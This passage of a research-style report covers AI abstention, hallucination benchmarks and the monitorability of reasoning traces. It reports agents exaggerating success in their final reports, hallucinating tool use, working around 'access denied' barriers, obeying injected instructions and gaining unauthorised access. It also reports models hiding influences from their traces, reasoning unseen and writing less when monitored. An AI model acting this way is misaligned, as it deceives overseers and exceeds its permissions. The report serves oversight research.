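At higher penalties, the models did not abstain often enough. With *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. A negative score at *L* = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At *L* = 9, fewer than 90% were right. This is a serious weakness for uses such as medicine, where errors are harmful enough to require a high threshold.

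The agreement check needs at least three calls to the model for each question, and it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes twice.

All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Ravikumar cites another penalised test from 2025, an index by Jackson and colleagues that deducts one point for each error. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave no more right answers than wrong ones.

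Models are much better at recognising that they do not know something when the gap in their knowledge is easy to see. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented microbe names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. Models treated between 0.5% (GPT-5-nano) and 92% (Llama 3.2 3B, a small model) of the invented names as real. GPT-5 recognised 97.5% of the names as unknown, yet it answered about 44% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly when no penalty for wrong answers was mentioned. A model has no stored information about an invented species, but it may partly remember a real vice president's term of office.

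### What reasoning training does to abstention

Models that think before they answer notice less often that they cannot answer, according to the best-known test of this, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It contains 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary fact. For example, one user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. To cover mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took questions from three existing benchmarks and deleted everything before the final question.

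A reply counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Another language model classified the replies, and its classifications matched those of human judges 88% of the time. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than small ones. Results varied far more with the type of question, from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details.

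To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were better at answerable questions but about 24% worse, on average, at abstaining when they should. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics, their strongest subject, where they often made up facts missing from the problems. When one of them, s1.1, could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematical problems and fell on another.

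This 24% is an average over only two pairs of models, both from early 2025. Their developers had trained them to imitate other models' reasoning, so the comparison provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, provides separate evidence. Its models abstained less after the stage that rewarded correct answers to mathematical problems. Changing the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, declined 63% of SimpleQA questions, which is a clear sign that reasoning does not have to make a model guess.

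Agents can also hallucinate tools. Ravikumar describes experiments by Yin and colleagues (2026) on tasks for which an agent had either no tool or only an irrelevant one. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made agents more likely to call a tool that did not exist, even when they were trained only on school mathematics, without tools. A hospital agent with this fault might report that it had paged the surgeon through a paging system it was never connected to. Instructions in the prompt helped only slightly, and further training against the fault made the agents less useful. Ravikumar suggests that the training teaches a model always to produce something, and that this habit spreads to other tasks. This explanation fits the results but remains an interpretation.

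A model often notices that a question lacks necessary information but answers it anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The question does not state the rate for the first 16 minutes. A typical reasoning model notes the omission within a few sentences, then assumes a rate, works through thousands of tokens of cases and gives an exact price.

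Li and Gu measured how often Qwen3-4B, a small open model, recognizes that a question is unanswerable but answers it anyway. On 404 unanswerable questions, the model identified the problem in its reasoning trace nearly four times out of five. It still gave an answer in 42.7% of those cases, or about a third of all the unanswerable questions. Given one solvable and one unanswerable question, a simple classifier they trained on the model's internal activity could tell which was which about 96% of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem has a solution but fail to abstain when it has none.

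This should make the fault easier to fix. Many models already recognise when information is missing, which would be hard to teach, so they need only learn to act on it.

### Asking the model to abstain

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Li and Gu used two sentences to tell the model to answer if the question gave enough information and to abstain otherwise. Qwen3-4B's rate of correct abstention rose from 47.0% to 74.8%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 90.6% to 90.3%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

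A deployer can add such an instruction today without access to the model's inner workings, but it works only while it is in the prompt. Even with the instruction, Qwen3-4B still failed on a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A more thorough approach is to change what training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it encourages guessing over abstaining, as the benchmarks do. Ravikumar lists several groups that have instead trained models with separate rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors. An abstention earns more than an error, which applies the penalty *L* during training.

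Alternatively, the model can state a confidence *q* with every answer, and training can reward honesty about it. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and set the reward at

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The squared gap is known as the Brier score. If the model's true chance of being right is *p*, its average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

The slope of the average reward with respect to the stated confidence *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, the model's chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only about 0.24 if it states 95%. When *q* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², so being right more often also increases the reward.

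This method is appealing because training does not have to fix a threshold. The election office can withhold answers below 90% confidence, and a quiz website can show everything. As with any selective prediction, a stricter threshold withholds more useful answers. Results with stated confidence have been uneven. Kirichenko and colleagues cite one study in which fine-tuning improved stated confidence, and others in which stated confidence was a weak guide to accuracy or did not carry over to new kinds of question.

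### Abstain-R1

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) wanted a model that abstains and explains what is missing. One of their examples gives an equation for *x* and asks for the value of *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A useful reply would be that *y* is undefined.

They started from Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, and trained it in two steps.

1. The model imitated about 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model. The examples for unanswerable questions ended in an abstention and an explanation.
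2. Reinforcement learning followed, on a mixture of roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On unanswerable ones, "I don't know" earned 0.3, with another 0.7 if a second model accepted the explanation, and any other reply earned 0.

Every reply could also earn a point for following the required format. The table compares the result with the starting model and two variants of the training.

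| Model | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains and explains correctly | Right on answerable questions | Wrongly abstains on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| No penalty for wrongly abstaining | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |

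Abstain-R1 abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, which abstained on 52.2%. Liang and colleagues say that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the starting model. But the same training without unanswerable questions would have produced a model that gets 67.5% of the answerable ones right, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about ten points. Abstain-R1 also declines one answerable question in five.

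Abstain-R1's reward also fails to discourage guessing on answerable questions. A wrong answer carries no penalty, while an abstention loses a point, so a model that recognises a sound question but doesn't know the answer should always guess. Abstain-R1 learns to spot faulty questions, but this reward would not discourage it from inventing a meaning for "PGGB", because asking what the term means is an answerable question. To do that, the training would also have to penalise wrong answers, as the threshold rule does.

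### Learning from a single payphone call

Li and Gu's method, AbstentionOPSD, trains a model to behave as it already does when given the two-sentence instruction, even without that instruction. The training does not require labelled questions or correct answers.

1. The model, without the instruction, makes 32 attempts at the payphone problem.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, with the instruction in its prompt, reads each attempt. At every token, it gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
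3. Training adjusts the first model so that its probabilities move towards the copy's.
4. The cycle repeats ten times.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the model in training and the copy disagree at each token. It is the sum over all possible next tokens of *s* × ln(*s*/*t*), where *s* is the probability from the model in training and *t* is the probability from the copy. For example, at a point in the trace where the model must either assume a rate or stop, if the model gives these options 80% and 20% and the copy gives them 30% and 70%, the divergence is about 0.53. If both give 80% and 20%, the divergence is zero and the model learns nothing from that point. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the model is about to invent something.

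After ten rounds, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%. These included questions on history and graduate-level science, although the only training example was about a payphone. When its trace showed that it had noticed a problem, it still answered 4.5% of the time, down from 42.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. One pass through more than 1,100 varied problems with the same method raised abstention only to 76.7%. Li and Gu attribute the smaller gain to the solvable problems in the set, on which the model and its copy already agreed.

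A control experiment supports the researchers' explanation of why the method works. They restored the missing sentence about the initial rate and trained on this solvable version. Abstention stayed at 45.8%, so the original effect had come from the missing fact.

Li and Gu tested only Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The smallest, with 1.7 billion, abstained correctly less often with their method than with the plain instruction. The method also works only if the copy detects the problem. If both versions are confident in the same wrong date, there is no disagreement to learn from. Li and Gu suggest using a stronger teacher or a search tool in such cases.

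### Would shorter reasoning help?

Experiments so far give limited support to the idea of rewarding models for reasoning less, which a developer might try if models invent missing facts during long reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a smaller reasoning budget reduced s1.1's accuracy on the questions it could answer.

Shorter traces also do not reliably lead to abstention, since a model can write less and still guess. Before training, Qwen3-4B wrote about 4,500 tokens on an average unanswerable question. Training on the solvable payphone problem cut this to about 2,100, the same length as after training on the unanswerable version, but did not change abstention. Training on another solvable problem cut it to 1,500 and raised abstention to 60.9%, well short of 86.1%. Models that learn to stop when information is missing do write less. Abstain-R1's replies became shorter during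 training, although its reward did not depend on length.

### Can a system abstain too often?

Every remedy here makes the system withhold some right answers, so the objection that abstention can make a system useless is a serious one. Whether the loss is too great depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how often people ask questions the system cannot answer.

Abstaining can sometimes prevent many wrong answers while losing few right ones. Per 1,000 SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini gave 560 fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and 46 fewer right ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a twelfth as much harm as a right one does good.

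The tests of trained abstention are less reassuring because more than half of Li and Gu's test questions were unanswerable. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 questions a service receives are unanswerable, and Qwen3-4B performs as it did in their test. The two-sentence instruction would fix about 6 failures on those 20 and lose about 3 right answers among the other 980. Training with AbstentionOPSD would fix about 8 and lose about 34. Using the training instead of the instruction therefore fixes about two more failures but loses roughly 31 more right answers, which makes sense only if an invented answer is at least about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary abstention. A developer should measure the share of unanswerable questions in real use before choosing how strongly to train a model to abstain.

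A model can abstain and still help the user. In the dog example, it can explain that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram and ask for the dog's weight. AbstentionBench would count that as an abstention, and the owner would probably find it more useful than a number. For factual questions, a search tool can often find the answer the model lacks. The objection is strongest against a refusal that gives no reason, so it was a good idea to let Abstain-R1 earn 0.7 points for its explanation.

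Declining to answer for lack of knowledge is also different from refusing a harmful request, though both can look unhelpful. Li and Gu checked that their training had not made the model overly cautious. After training, it refused 98.4% of harmful requests, up from 93.8%, and none of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

### Changing the benchmarks

Training a model to abstain will still lower its accuracy on most public rankings. Kalai and colleagues therefore want existing benchmarks to state penalties for wrong answers. They doubt that separate tests for hallucination will have much effect while the main rankings reward guessing.

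Ravikumar asks that benchmarks score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, publish how often each model abstains, break results down by capability, and report calibration next to accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores 25% by guessing and 0% by abstaining. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would remove the advantage of guessing.

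Calibration figures alone would not be enough. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that got every answer wrong and gave each one 0% confidence would have no calibration error and a perfect Brier score.

In practice, penalties require an accurate answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU questions. A perfect model marked wrong on all of those would lose 6.5 points under ordinary scoring. With *L* = 9, its score would drop from 100 to about 35, and it would seem badly overconfident. High penalties, which matter most for medicine and law, are therefore usable only on tests with very carefully checked answers.

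Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their proposal is limited because users seldom say how sure they want a system to be. A model that adjusts well to a stated penalty may therefore still misjudge the stakes when a voter asks for a deadline. A company or public office that runs the service can state the penalty in its instructions to the model, but someone who uses a general chatbot directly has to rely on the threshold the developer chose.

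## Can a system's account of its own reasoning be trusted?

A reasoning trace can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the final answer. For example, a model may write in its trace that a question lacks a necessary fact and then answer it anyway. How far an overseer can rely on traces depends on three properties that people often confuse. A trace is readable if a person can follow the text. It is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. It is useful for monitoring if a reader can tell from it that something has gone wrong, even when the account is incomplete.

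Suppose the hospital's report-drafting model writes that it sees no bleeding because both sides of the brain look alike. If the model really wrote "no bleeding" because the referral note said "probably migraine", the trace is readable but unfaithful. It can still be useful. For example, if the trace also describes a comparison with an earlier scan that does not exist, the radiologist knows to distrust the draft, whatever the model's real reason was.

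Researchers often assume that a readable trace explains the model. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

### The hint experiment

Nobody can yet read a model's real reasons directly from its internal computations, so researchers plant a reason and see whether the trace mentions it. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it with more models, in four steps:

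1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced it.
4. Another model reads the trace and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by a hint whose reasoning traces acknowledge the hint. In Anthropic's experiment it was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones.

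The kind of hint made a large difference.

| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

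Mentions of apparent cheating were far more common in the traces than mentions of deference to an expert or to an earlier answer. This is a problem for the hospital, where a colleague's opinion in the referral note is much more likely to influence the system than a stolen answer key.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the gap. The definition alone can change the result a lot. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9% with a classifier that checked whether the answer depended on the hint. It was 97.3% with one that accepted a mention of the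 professor's view, so that a trace could pass if it quoted the professor and then gave an invented, unrelated argument for C. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the researcher says what counted as an acknowledgement.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these tests may measure incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. A model's computation runs through many parts of the network at once, so any short text must leave most of it out. A developer who trained models to pass hint tests might only teach them to mention hints. The distinction matters to scientists studying what a trace represents, but it matters less to a radiologist, because an account that omits the decisive factor will mislead the radiologist either way.

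In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) also looked for unfaithful traces on ordinary questions, without planted hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. Reasoning models did this less than ordinary models, but they were not entirely faithful.

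### Why hard tasks make traces more informative

A model can do only a limited amount of computing before it writes each token. It can use a hint such as "the answer is C" within that limit, so the hint need not appear in its written reasoning. A longer calculation has to be written out in steps, much as most people need paper to multiply two large numbers.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, with whole-number answers that are hard to guess, and added a clue to each. If the model then got the problem right, it must have used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange containing a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta and a remark that adding four to the brainteaser's solution gives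 the answer to the mathematics problem.

In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written steps. METR found only three of these in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's. METR illustrates it with an imagined trace for the clue "7 + 8 * 2", in which the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, later asks what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The account of where the numbers came from is false, but a reader can see that the model never solved the original problem.

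METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problem, the trace and the answer without seeing the clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Despite this accuracy, false alarms would outnumber correct flags where clue use is rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, the detector would flag about 99 of them and about 376 answers that did not, so nearly four in five flags would be wrong.

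The models METR tested date from 2025, and its prompt pushed them to use the clues. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including recent ones, on questions they could usually answer correctly. When a simple hint pointed to a wrong answer, every model gave that answer without acknowledging the hint more often than it would have given it with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint required calculation, the largest difference was 5 points.

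But one model may need to write out steps for a task that another can do without them. In the same experiments, most models needed written steps to multiply multi-digit numbers, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Encouragingly, models often wrote the steps even when they didn't need them, but Dhoot and Hao warn that this is a habit that training could remove.

### Influences that the written steps leave out

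A model's reasoning trace can omit something important even when the model needs the trace to reach its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models patient records and asked for one of ten thyroid diagnoses. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of being right if forced to answer immediately, so the trace could not be a justification for an answer the model already had.

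They ran each case many times with the patient's sex in the record and many times without it. Let *p*₁ be the share of correct answers with the sex included and *p*₀ the share without it. The sex must then have influenced at least

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the correct answers. If the model is right 50% of the time with it and 40% without it, that minimum is 20%. Bürger and colleagues divide the share of traces that use the sex as a reason by this minimum, and cap the result at 1. If only 1% of the traces use it, the score is 0.05.

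For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and an entry about the thyroid hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as a reason, so both scores were close to zero. Sex can be a good medical reason, and the diagnoses were right, but a doctor reading the trace would not know that sex had influenced them.

In a further test, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the patient's sex and inserted it only after the model had settled on an answer, which produced about 7% of the usual effect. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning, although the text did not mention it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers an explanation consistent with this result. A model makes many small choices about what to consider next as it writes a trace, and a hidden factor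 can bias each one while every sentence still looks plausible.

That essay adds that such nudges can produce some harmful behaviour but cannot support a complicated hidden plan. Bürger and colleagues likewise expect traces to reveal anything a model must work on for many consecutive steps, but they tested only harmless behaviour in models of up to 31 billion parameters, and larger models may differ. If they are right, a clean trace is fairly good evidence against an elaborate scheme but poor evidence against bias, which is the more common danger for a hospital or a welfare office.

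Traces are still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors that could read traces outperformed those that saw only a model's actions, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor. It describes frontier models as generally but not perfectly monitorable. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. An overseer is safer with a second kind of evidence, such as the scan itself.

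### The trend since 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked these properties in its pre-release tests of frontier models. In May 2026 it published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that oversight could become harder. On 2 December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported that many of the properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

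The clearest change is that models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The estimated limit for earlier models was about six minutes. This weakens the reassurance in METR's result, which applies only to tasks that force a model to write. If the ability carries over from mathematics to other work, a model could make many everyday decisions without producing any relevant text for an overseer to read, though tasks that would take a person days should still leave a written record.

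Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning traces when told to, though they struggle to do this over very long traces. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for ordinary use.

Models also often consider that they may be in a test. In one evaluation before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning trace that evaluators were reading it. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently, but testers can no longer assume that good behaviour in an evaluation predicts good behaviour in a hospital, or that a measurement of how openly a model reasons will hold outside the test. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

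The developers' findings are consistent with this. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and that OpenAI reported a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) had noted at Astra's release in September that it performed better and was harder to monitor.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that predict text better after pretraining can reason more without writing that reasoning in a trace. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. Reasoning without a trace and controlling the trace are not direct measures of monitorability,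 but together they led Wang and colleagues to expect that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### Agents' reports on their own work

Someone who delegates a long task to an agent usually reads only its final report. That report is separate from the agent's reasoning trace and can be wrong even if the trace is sound. Suppose a company asks an agent to find a cheaper way to train a model. After a week of experiments, the agent's method delivers a tenth of the savings the company hoped for, but the agent reports success.

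If an agent's final report exaggerates how much a method saves, a manager who relies on the report alone might adopt a method that barely works. Measuring the savings independently would reveal the exaggeration. Overseers who treat an agent's plan as proof of what it will do are likely to trust its final report too.

Developers have begun to test for the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model deceives users about its coding work and on how it behaves when its search tool is broken. Deployers can run smaller checks by comparing an agent's claims with records the agent did not write. If the hospital's agent reports that it paged the surgeon at 02:10, the deployer can check the paging system's log. A claim that an experiment succeeded is harder to check because somebody has to run the experiment again.

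### Readable reasoning as a design requirement

Because developers' choices affect how much a trace reveals, some researchers want developers to protect its monitorability deliberately. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers of frontier models to consider how each design decision affects monitorability. They called monitorability fragile and recommended using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods. The authors included researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton was among the experts who endorsed the paper.

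*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, suggests that a developer might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its traces much less legible. The brief adds that other considerations may override this, and gives the example of process supervision, which trains a model on the quality of its intermediate steps. This may improve safety, but because it trains the trace directly, the model may learn to write steps that look good whether or not they reflect its reasoning.

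Readable reasoning takes more computing power. Guan and colleagues found that a developer can replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length. The smaller model matches the larger one's abilities and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing overall. For the hospital, that might mean a slower and more expensive draft report, which is reasonable if somebody reads the trace but has little benefit otherwise.

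Keeping reasoning readable could become a much greater disadvantage if the most capable future designs do most of their reasoning without text. A developer who refused such a design would fall behind competitors who adopted it, and a voluntary promise to refuse is weakest under that pressure. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that technical and commercial pressures could end the ability to read models' reasoning.

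Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would at least make the change visible by having companies work with outside evaluators on verified reports about how long a chain of reasoning their models can carry out unseen. The reports would cover all general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. The evaluators would not need to see the designs, because interviews with employees and a way for employees to report false statements could be enough.

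A rule requiring only readable text could do harm, because a developer could easily meet it by training models to write tidy explanations with little connection to their answers. A better rule would require evidence that people or monitors can detect specified faults from the trace. The hint and thyroid experiments show how to collect such evidence, though the results depend on the definitions the tester chooses.

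### Hidden and summarised traces

Some developers show users only a summary of the reasoning trace. This can meet the developer's own need for oversight, since its monitors can still read the full trace. It helps a hospital using the system much less, because the hospital cannot check whether the summary left out something important.

The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning trace, because a user who sees only the answer would miss most of the trace's acknowledgements of the hint. Young searched for words that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The keyword search was crude, but the gap appeared in all 12 models.

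Hiding the full trace from customers is defensible. If customers read every line, the developer has a reason to train the model to sound polite and confident throughout, which could make the trace less informative. One compromise is to apply no training to the original trace, keep it for a fixed period, and let auditors and accident investigators read it. A hospital's contract with the developer would have to require this, because the AI Act requires the hospital to keep only the logs under its control, and these probably don't include a trace stored on the developer's servers.

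### Does accountability need readable reasoning?

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder for people to scrutinise. They begin with incidents in 2026 in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. In one case, agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

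Some kinds of accountability do not depend on knowing why an agent acted. A court could order a company to pay for damage its agent caused, just as the owner of a burst water tank may have to pay for damage to a neighbour's home. But an investigator needs evidence about the agent's reasoning to tell whether it misread an instruction, followed a malicious one or pursued a goal of its own. The answer helps establish who was careless and what has to change before anyone turns the agent on again. O'Keefe and Winter's case is strong for incidents like these, and reasoning traces also tend to be most informative on long tasks.

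Traces are less useful to someone who wants to challenge a single decision. Suppose a woman suspects that a welfare office's system refused her claim because of her sex. If the system resembles the thyroid models, the trace may never mention her sex. The office could run thousands of claims with the claimant's sex removed and learn whether it affects decisions in general. But Bürger and colleagues stress that such an experiment cannot show whether it influenced any particular answer. An official would have to decide her claim again from the file and give reasons that don't depend on the system's account.

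## Are users told what a system cannot do, and do they act on it?

A developer may know from its tests that a model often gets a certain kind of question wrong, while the person who asks such a question does not. The developer's findings may be in a long technical document that the company or public office using the model has not read, and the user's screen may have room for only one sentence of warning.

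System cards and instructions for use serve different purposes. The instructions that EU law will require for the CT tool cover one product with one purpose, so they can name the patients, scanners and kinds of bleeding it works for. A system card covers a general-purpose model before anyone has settled on a use. It usually focuses on the model's dangerous abilities, handling of harmful requests, behaviour as an agent and benchmark scores. A hospital that builds a report-drafting tool on such a model receives the card but has to write the instructions for its staff itself.

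### What a buyer could learn from one system card

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The table lists some of the limits in the card and what a hospital or office could do about each.

| Limit | How OpenAI states it | What a buyer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions in office software | 3.0% of test runs with default instructions | Block payments and access to confidential files |
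| Working around a barrier, such as an "access denied" error | 19% of test runs | Close the other routes to the same data |
| Obeying instructions that an attacker hides in a file or web page | 8.5% success for attackers allowed 15 attempts | Keep an agent that reads outside email away from patient records |
| Quality of answers to clinicians | 64.7 out of 100 | Compare models |
| False statements of fact | "Substantially fewer" than the previous model | Run its own test |
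| Monitorability | Lower than the previous model's | Keep evidence other than the reasoning trace |

The figures on unwanted actions are the most useful to an office. OpenAI tested the model in realistic email, browser and sales software, on tasks with ambiguous instructions, and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised payments. By default, the model receives a confirmation policy, which tells it when to pause for the user's approval. The policy lowered the rate of unwanted outcomes only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). An office could conclude that telling the agent to ask first does not protect confidential files. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so ordinary work should produce fewer failures, but the results don't show how many fewer.

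Astra's medical score, 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, is harder to use. The benchmark grades answers against lists of criteria, so the score does not mean that 35.3% of the answers were wrong. A hospital can use it to rank Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 60.5, but not to estimate how often a draft report would mention an earlier scan that never took place. OpenAI also revised Astra's health scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original tests, so a copy of the card saved on release day has the wrong numbers.

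To measure hallucinations, OpenAI used conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported factual errors. It checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. This is a sensible way to compare two models on hard cases, but OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. In another test, OpenAI removed the search tool from tasks that needed it and counted how often the model failed to admit that the tool was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. That is a large improvement, but a tenfold difference could mean rates of 50% and 5% or 1% and 0.1%, which an office would treat very differently.

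Some of the most useful limits are simple. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives June 2026 as the models' knowledge cutoff. An election office can act on that by giving the models every deadline set since then. The card's warning on page 11 that "output quality varies by language" is too vague to help an office that serves Spanish speakers, and the section on multilingual performance begins on page 199.

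Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 on factual questions without web access. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so a model could get 0.57 by answering 57% of the questions correctly and declining the rest, or by answering all of them and getting 21.5% wrong. Anthropic therefore reports abstentions separately, and discloses that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5.

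Users can act on a stated limitation even when it has no number attached. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion from a biology exercise that Claude Mythos 5.2 supports literature review very well but is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". A research manager who reads this knows to have a specialist check any claim that an idea is new. Anthropic's card for the model also reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes as a result. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the other safety results.

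### Independent measures of disclosure

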